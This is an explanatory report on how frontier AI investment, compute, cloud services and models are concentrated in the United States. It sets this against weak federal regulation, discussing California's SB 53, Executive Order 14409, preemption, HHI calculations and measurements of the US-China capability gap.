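# The concentration of frontier AI in the United States and its weak translation into governance

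## Frontier AI companies and the ways a government can regulate them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains such models. As of December 2026, the main American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Most people use frontier models as chatbots or coding assistants, and increasingly as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

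The highest capability available changes every few months, which makes it hard to define in law. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the largest AI developers, uses the amount of computation that went into a model. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead has the Director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer can work out in advance whether it will cross California's threshold, but that threshold becomes outdated as computing gets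 cheaper, and the law has a state department propose updates every year. The federal test is more closely tied to the danger, but the public cannot check a classified threshold.

### From chip to product

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips running together for weeks. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the number at tens to hundreds of thousands for a frontier project. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022, so a hundred thousand of them would have cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

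The chain starts with chip designers, the largest of which is Nvidia. Its chips supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design their own. Most of these companies own no chip factories and send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build, and it packages each chip with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The OECD paper *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites a 2024 statement by TSMC's leaders that 99% of the world's AI chips use the company's technology. The share is probably a little lower now, since Huawei has had to build a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025.

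Nvidia pays for manufacturing and memory, often long in advance, and recovers that money and much more from the companies that fill data centres with its chips. Its supply commitments had reached $390 billion by November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator. Nvidia announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, including $107.6 billion from data centres. By secwatch.observer's breakdown, $60.1 billion of the data centre revenue came from hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest data centres (chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds and from industrial and other business customers. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products.

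A lab that does not own enough data centres rents chips, with the power and cooling they need, through a cloud contract with a hyperscaler or a specialist such as CoreWeave or Nebius. OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models) this way, and compute is their largest expense. Epoch AI found that chips and computing time take 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which it could get a breakdown. Subscribers pay the lab a monthly fee, and businesses pay according to how much text a model reads and writes for them. Many people use the products for free, and investors' money covers part of the gap between revenue and costs.

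Some companies own more than one link in the AI supply chain. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains the Gemini models and sells products that run on them. Nvidia, which also designs chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

A government can regulate any part of the AI supply chain where a company, machine or customer falls under its laws. The United States can directly regulate Nvidia, the hyperscalers and American AI labs. TSMC's main factories and ASML's workshops fall under other governments' jurisdiction, although the United States has restricted Huawei's access to TSMC.

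### Kinds of government action

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds everyone it covers until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. California's SB 53 is the clearest example for frontier AI. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law enforces these duties with civil penalties.

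Legislators rarely settle every detail, so they often let an agency set the rest by rule. These rules have the force of law, but only within the limits of the statute that authorizes them. Under California's SB 53, for example, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that accepts a federal reporting standard in place of the state's, as long as the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that opts for the federal standard and then fails to meet it has broken California law.

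An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and a later president can revoke it. It can put a new duty on private companies only if the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power. Executive Order 14409 therefore directs cabinet secretaries and agency heads to design, within 60 days, a way of examining frontier models before release.

The order asked officials to design a voluntary framework that companies may join or leave without legal penalty. A lab that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Some labs had already agreed to something similar. EY, the accounting firm, notes that on May 5 the administration announced voluntary early-access agreements between several developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department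 office that tests frontier models. It is hard to judge from outside how voluntary the new framework is in practice. Officials finalised it in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. The order itself rules out reading it as authority for a compulsory licence, so Conner is judging how the system operates rather than describing its legal form.

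The government can also set terms as a customer. Procurement conditions apply only to companies that want to sell to the state, but those companies may well accept them for a large contract. According to a summary by the law firm Skadden (2025), the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 would require the frontier models that federal agencies buy to reflect "objective truth".

An export control forbids companies to send listed goods or technology to certain destinations, or requires them to get a licence first. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, and loosened them in part later that year. Legally, these controls are mostly agency rules too, but they are worth treating separately because officials can change them quickly and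 because they apply to hardware, several steps before any model in the supply chain.

A court can strike down a statute with a single ruling, but only if someone brings it a dispute. xAI has sued to overturn a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and the federal Department of Justice has joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. So the federal government can oppose a state's AI law in court without passing one of its own.

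### Federal law, state law and preemption

Congress and the fifty state legislatures can all pass laws on AI. The states have a general power, called the police power, to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, but when a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. This displacement of state law is called preemption.

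*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, explains how federal law can override state law. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation states which state laws it overrides. It is implied when a court infers preemption from the structure and purpose of a federal law. A court may find that federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room, as with nuclear safety. It may also find that the two laws conflict, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Judges sometimes begin by presuming that Congress did not mean to override the states' police power. The Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently, so the outcome depends heavily on the exact words Congress chooses.

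The draft Great American AI Act of 2026, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would preempt state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. States could still apply their general laws to AI companies and regulate the use of AI systems after release. It is unclear how much of SB 53 would survive, because the law concerns how labs develop models, but some of its duties begin only when a lab releases one.

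Supporters of preemption usually want a single set of national rules, written by people with national expertise, instead of rules that vary by state. Opponents value states' ability to experiment and to answer to their own voters. Congress can also override state law without replacing it. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, barred states from regulating air fares while phasing out federal control of them. Preemption can therefore mean either a federal standard that replaces state standards or a ban on state standards with no federal standard in their place.

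So far, there is little federal AI law that could preempt state law. In July 2025, the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI regulation (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) found in March 2026 that no significant federal AI legislation or regulation had followed the White House's policy statements, while 38 states had adopted AI laws in 2025.

### Concentration, capacity and choice

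That contrast underlies the claim that frontier AI is concentrated in the United States but that this position has not given the US government a comparable capacity to regulate it.

There is strong evidence that AI investment and compute are concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. In *Inside the AI Index*, a digest of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, Lynch (2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China, but warns that private figures leave out a lot of Chinese state money. The American lead in performance is much smaller. The best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026, so a country can have most of the investment and compute without having a monopoly on capable models.

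The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal law that gives broad authority over the development or use of AI. Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defence legislation. The flow of proposals has not slowed. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens before both chambers in September 2026. Meanwhile, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute, California "has become the test bed for frontier model governance".

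The word "comparable" in the claim is ambiguous. It is fairer to ask whether public officials can find out what the labs are doing, judge whether it is safe, and enforce their decisions across an industry of this size than whether a regulator's budget rises in step with Nvidia's revenue.

A government may have no rule for frontier AI companies because it lacks leverage, lacks regulatory capacity, or has made a political choice not to use them. Leverage is a government's ability to make a company comply because the company, its assets or its customers are within reach. Regulatory capacity is the standing legal authority, information, expertise, money and enforcement powers that let a government make and apply rules.

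Export controls show that a government can have great leverage over a company and still lack the capacity to enforce its rules. The United States can forbid Nvidia from making a sale, but it needs inspectors, records and money to find chips that have been smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (the unit converts different chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total performance). The range is very wide, but the middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

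It is harder to tell how far weak regulation reflects a choice by the government. Executive Order 14409 opens by attributing the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", which reads as a deliberate policy of restraint. The order also disclaims any compulsory licence. But a president would probably have needed a new statute to impose one, so the disclaimer may reflect a lack of power rather than a choice.

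Advocates of restraint make a serious case. As the Congressional Research Service summarises it, they argue that existing laws already cover many of the harms, that rules for a fast-moving technology are hard to get right, that compliance would weigh most on small companies, and that the country could lose its lead to competitors abroad. Those who want broad federal rules answer that legal certainty and public trust would help the industry. If the advocates of restraint are right, the lack of a federal law is intended and not a failure. The government would still need people who can tell when restraint has become dangerous. Congress could decide to license frontier models in a single session, but the government would then have to find the staff to test them.

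## How concentration is measured, and the American share of frontier models

The claim that frontier AI is concentrated in the United States is about national share, meaning one country's portion of a world total such as models, chips or investment, regardless of how many firms hold it. This is different from firm concentration, the degree to which a few companies of any nationality hold a market. The evidence for firm concentration is weaker, at least for models and cloud services.

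Economists usually measure firm concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist scores 100² = 10,000, while a hundred firms with 1% each score 100. Squaring the shares gives large firms most of the weight, so rough estimates of small firms' shares have little effect on the score. The same calculation works for countries' shares, but the result then means something different.

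### One country, several firms

Take AI venture capital, the money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for part of their ownership. On the OECD's figures for 2025, American companies received about 75% of the world total, companies in the European Union 6%, and companies in China and the United Kingdom 5% each. Treating the EU as one country, the sum is:

75² + 6² + 5² + 5² = 5,625 + 36 + 25 + 25 = 5,711

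The other 9% went to places with smaller shares, which can add only a few dozen points. The index is therefore about 5,700, nearly all of it from the American share.

Synergy Research Group estimates that in late 2025 Amazon had 28% of the world market for cloud services, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%. The squares of these shares add up to 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421. Many smaller providers share the remaining 37%. If none of them has more than 4%, they add at most about 150 points, so the index by firm lies between roughly 1,400 and 1,600.

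Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. Cloud services are below that line, but if Microsoft bought Google's cloud business, the index would rise by 2 × 21 × 14 = 588 points, to more than 2,000.

The venture capital figure is about three times the guidelines' threshold, but the guidelines were written to help officials judge whether a merger would weaken competition, not to assess countries. The United States does not set prices or bargain with investors as a single firm would, and the American companies behind the 75% compete with one another for that money. A high score for a country means that one legal system has authority over most of the industry.

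The cloud market is much more concentrated by country than by firm. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American, so the US share is at least 63%, which alone adds 63², or 3,969, to the country score. The market therefore scores about 4,000 by country, compared with about 1,500 by firm. One country can dominate an industry while several of its firms compete hard with each other. Its government then has jurisdiction over the main companies but has to deal with each of them.

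### Counting notable models

The most quoted counts of AI models by country come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Including Hong Kong, China's total is 31.

Researchers at Epoch AI pick notable models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or being highly cited, so their list doesn't cover all AI models. It also isn't limited to frontier models. The University of Illinois, for example, had three entries in 2025, as many as Meta.

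Comparing these figures with those in earlier editions of the Index can mislead, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. The 2024 edition gave the United States 61 notable models for 2023 and China 15, and the 2025 edition gave them 40 and 15 for 2024. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that China's count had doubled in a year, but the doubling is probably an artefact of comparing two editions. Stanford HAI found in the updated data that releases fell in every major region between 2024 and 2025. If so, the updated Chinese count for 2024 must be above 30, rather than the 15 first reported.

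The 2025 list is more useful for comparing concentration by country with concentration by firm, because it covers both. Of its 95 models, OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5, and no other organisation released more than 4. Based on shares of the 95 models, the HHI is about 3,800 by country and about 900 by organisation. These figures are rough because a joint project can count for more than one country or organisation, but such double counting can't explain so large a gap.

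Counts also give a small model the same weight as a flagship, and companies differ in how many versions they release. Fewer American companies compete at the very top than the list suggests. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes three American "frontier champions" facing a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs.

### How far ahead the American models are

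A count of models does not show whose are best. The usual figure for comparing quality is the 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models in March 2026. It comes from the Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Stanford HAI reports a rating of 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

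The percentage means little, because only differences between ratings matter on this scale. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6% without changing any predicted result. By the standard chess formula, a 39-point difference means the American model should win about 56 of every 100 votes that are not ties. In February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 points of OpenAI's o1, the odds were practically even.

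Arena votes record which answers people prefer, which is not quite the same as what a model can do. Stanford HAI also cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who argued that developers can test private variants on the site and that training on Arena-style data raises a model's ranking there.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale instead of using votes. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this scale. Epoch AI has used the index to express the gap between the United States and China as a length of time. For each day, the researchers took the best Chinese model then available and found the last date on which the best American model had been no better, treating scores within one point as equal.

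From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by less than four. The widest gap was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4 for the first time. Every model that led the index in those years came from a lab that Epoch AI counts as American.

For 2026, the closest equivalent compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the American frontier models are closed. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open model was four months behind the closed models on average. The estimate rises to six months if an open model has to beat the closed model's score outright, rather than come close enough that the difference could be chance.

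Open models are an imperfect proxy for Chinese models. The best Chinese model on the Arena in March was not open-weight, and it rated 10 points above the best open one, so open models' ratings may slightly understate what Chinese labs can do. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too small because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because leading closed labs do not always release their best models.

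In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some people concluded that China had closed the gap with the United States. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In the same article, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lag American ones by six to eight months. Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed in *On Kimi K3*. The model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, and Mowshowitz expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

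Measurements from later in the year support something in between. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another combined index, from Artificial Analysis, to measure how much earlier a closed model had first matched each open model's score. On December 3, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

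The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on November 4. It then grew by a day each day because nobody released a better open model, so any single figure for the Chinese lag depends a good deal on the measurement date. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

American labs kept overtaking one another at the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall on Epoch AI's index but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 had joined GPT-6 Astra at the top, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than Gemini had been since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, the top two were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2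 Astra, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The American lead looks larger in cybersecurity, which matters because Executive Order 14409 defines covered frontier models by their cyber capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model in this field, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei's company competes with the Chinese labs, but Barry's measurement falls at the low end of his range.

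In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) forecasts that the gap may widen to up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The December figures do not show this widening yet.

### Which country a lab belongs to

All these comparisons depend on which labs count as American. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works for an institution based there, so a model can belong to two countries. This rule works well enough for a university laboratory but is harder to apply to a company with its staff in one country and its owner in another.

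Google DeepMind is the most important case. Its founders started it in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and it still has its headquarters and many of its researchers there. The AI Index credits the United Kingdom with one notable model for 2025, and its table of organisations lists DeepMind's work under Google, which has 12. Epoch AI labelled DeepMind's models both American and British in its data to December 2025, but only American in its data to May 2026.

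DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the December 2025 data, at 154, two points above GPT-5.2. If DeepMind is counted as partly British, the leading model at the end of 2025 was partly British too. The finding that every frontier model since 2023 is American therefore depends on giving the owner's nationality more weight than the researchers' location.

That is the better choice for a study of regulation, because Google can decide what DeepMind trains and when it releases a model, and American authorities can give orders to Google. British authorities also have some leverage, because DeepMind's offices and employees in London are subject to British law. Counting each model under a single country hides this overlap.

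Mistral is the reverse case, a company founded in Paris in 2023 with early backing from American venture capital firms, including Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz. Epoch AI lists it as French, which seems right. A minority investor can advise and vote but cannot normally tell a company how to test its models, so American money in Mistral gives American regulators little power over it. Calling Mistral American would not change who leads either, because its best model was 87 points below the top of the Arena in March 2026.

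Open-weight models complicate things further because they can run far from the company that trained them. When Epoch AI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, it ran some of the tests through Fireworks, an American company that hosts other developers' models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day, twice what OpenAI handled for its business customers through its programming interface in late March. The US government could set rules for Fireworks, but it has no comparable way to make Moonshot test a model before training ends in Beijing.

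### Whether a thin lead amounts to dominance

A lead of three to seven months is short and may not amount to dominance. Most customers do not need the best model. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of businesses' queries, leaving OpenAI and Anthropic with the hardest 5%. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models.

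The objection is stronger for regulation than for business. Suppose Congress required American labs to withhold a dangerous capability. If Chinese labs kept to their recent pace, and nothing else stopped them, anyone could download a model with a similar capability within about half a year. The American law would have delayed access to the capability, which may be valuable, but would not have prevented it.

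Counts, capability, revenue and compute measure different things, and the difference is clearest between compute and capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, roughly 120 times as many as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3.2. The Grok figure is speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. Yet the two models score within a point of each other on the capabilities index, although DeepSeek's came out five months later. Grok 4 would count as a frontier model under California's threshold of 10^26 operations, while DeepSeek-V3.2 would fall far short.

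Which country leads in AI patents depends on whether one counts them or tries to judge their influence by citations. According to Stanford HAI, China received 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12%. But American patents account for 52% of the citations that AI patents have received from later patents since 2010, and Chinese patents for 30%.

The reply is correct, but "dominance" does not fit every measure. The United States dominates private investment and compute. Its lead in notable models is clear but not overwhelming, and its lead in capability is narrow. Since 2023, each new level of capability on Epoch AI's index has appeared first at a lab under American control. This matters most for a regulator that wants to examine a new capability before the public gets it, because the regulator must be able to reach the lab that develops it first. A lead of a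 few months matters much less to a government that wants to control how people use AI once it is widely available.

### Fewer researchers moving to the United States

The American lead also rests on people, many of them from abroad. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year. This figure measures net flow, or arrivals minus departures, so it would also fall if more people left while just as many came. As a twelve-month average, net flow to the United States dropped from a peak of 324.6 people in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. It remained positive, while India, Canada and Germany lost more people than they gained.

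The figures come from Zeki, a data company that tracks about 658,000 people with a record of contributing to AI research, datasets or new models. Stanford HAI explains that the data cover 21 countries but not China, so they cannot show whether researchers who once would have gone to California now stay in Beijing. Zeki takes locations from public career information and assumes that anyone who has not updated a profile is still in the last known place. The data therefore probably miss some recent moves, in both directions, and the 2025 figure is less certain than the older ones.

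Even so, late updates alone are unlikely to explain a fall this steep. The existing workforce is so large that the American position would take years to erode. Zeki counts about 220,500 of these people in the United States, more than four times as many as in India, the next on the list.

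## Who owns the cloud services and computing power behind frontier AI

The size of the American lead in compute depends on whether one counts chips by owner, user or place of manufacture. For example, Amazon owns the Trainium2 chips at its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, but Anthropic uses them and TSMC made them in Taiwan.

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) similarly distinguish where a company has its headquarters from where the work takes place. Swiss companies occupy nine positions in their map of the AI supply chain, but operations in Switzerland occupy only one. Vietnamese companies occupy one position, while operations in Vietnam occupy four. They warn that neither connection is enough to establish government control. Most American compute has both connections to the United States, so American authorities can in principle reach both the owner and the data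 center.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, roughly a quarter of the world's compute, or about 5 million H100-equivalents. Most of that came from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

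All five hyperscalers are American, so their combined 71% share makes the HHI by country at least 71², or about 5,000. The HHI by firm is probably between 1,200 and 1,500, depending on the individual shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. As in cloud services, the United States dominates through several companies rather than one.

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI uses the revenue of chip companies such as Nvidia to estimate how many chips of each type they have sold. It then divides the chips among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. To add up different types of chips, it converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI runs the calculation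 many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median result. For Google's TPUs, 90% of the results fell between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sets out most of the method's weak points. A chip's theoretical top speed does not measure how much useful work it does. The paper groups the buyers of a significant minority of the chips as "Other". Some data centres, including some of xAI's, have several owners, and the paper assigns these informally. The figures also count chips from when the chip company books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

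The estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would raise China's share from just over 5% to between 8% and 9%. Google alone would still own about three times as much.

### Where the chips are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) is the usual source for where AI computing power is located. In May 2025, it put about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covers large clusters that researchers could identify from public information. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The American share may therefore be somewhat too high.

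Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. It now uses a better method, based on customs records and data on China's own production. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so customs records show where many of them go next. In the first half of 2026 alone, the American share was 78%, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data. China received about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them were weaker models, partly because of American export controls.

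The 75% and 78% figures do not show a trend, because the first covers clusters that existed in May 2025 and the second covers six months of new chips. Customs records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

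Counting buildings is much less informative. One widely repeated count gives the United States 5,427 data centres, but it counts a site that hosts company websites or payroll systems the same as the largest AI campus. New Carlisle held around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 3% of the AI compute running worldwide. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than this campus. AI data centres also vary greatly in capacity. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

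American companies also build computing capacity abroad, so it can be owned in one country and located in another. In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 was to build the campus and operate it with several American companies, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of its first large section. Emirati authorities would control the site's land and electricity, while American authorities could still give orders to OpenAI and decide which chips Nvidia may ship.

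### Who uses the compute

Most frontier labs own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five labs used in December 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The last column compares each estimate with a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Lab | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
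|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the estimated total in use. That total is uncertain because chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still in boxes or half-built data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running, assuming a delay of three months between sale and use. With a six-month delay, only 12 million would have been running, and the five labs' share would rise to 51%. The labs therefore probably used less than half of the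 total, but this is not certain. OpenAI's share would be between 11% and 15%, depending on the delay.

Much of the rest has little to do with frontier models. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Gemini. Meta uses a large share of its chips to choose which posts and ads people see on Instagram and Facebook. Smaller AI developers and companies that run open-weight models use some of the remainder, though nobody has published a full breakdown.

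The labs' share of the world's compute is probably growing. OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and its compute grew about 17-fold over the next two years. In 2025 it roughly quadrupled, while the world total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute and the world total kept growing at those rates, their share would grow by a third each year. It would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% in about five.

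Epoch AI offers this calculation as an illustration and doubts that such growth can last. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the two labs had absorbed most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry did too.

### Shares of the cloud market

Cloud companies publish their revenue, so their market shares are easier to estimate than their stocks of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the world cloud market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each. Customers spent $168 billion in the quarter, 55% more than a year earlier.

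The three leaders had a combined share of 61%. That share had risen from 61% in 2023 to 63% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and has since fallen back. The companies that gained on them are also mostly American. Adding Oracle, SpaceX, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce brings the American share to at least 74%, so the market has become slightly less concentrated by firm, but American companies' share of it has not fallen.

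Other published totals for the three leaders are 67% or 68% because they count only public cloud, where many customers share a provider's machines. Synergy's main figure also counts hosted private cloud, where the provider sets machines aside for a single customer. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives the three leaders 63% of this wider market at the end of 2025 and 68% of public cloud alone. Their share of public cloud was 67% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years*.

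Journalists sometimes confuse the two. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives the leaders' share of all cloud infrastructure spending as 67%, but the individual shares it lists are 28%, 20% and 15%, which add up to 63%.

These figures don't measure AI compute. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but had no cloud business, so it doesn't appear in the rankings. Anthropic has 2% of the cloud market and owns very little hardware.

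### How a lab rents compute

A data centre developer or cloud company first secures land, permits and electricity, and puts up the building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that going from project approval to running chips takes about 24 months in the United States. The cloud company buys and installs the servers, which may contain Nvidia's chips or its own. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By the end of the year, it had cut this to weeks.

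A lab often signs its contract with a cloud company long before the machines are ready. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed with Amazon and Google to add several gigawatts of capacity over a number of years. Once a cluster is running, the lab's engineers load their software and data onto it remotely, while the cloud company maintains the machines.

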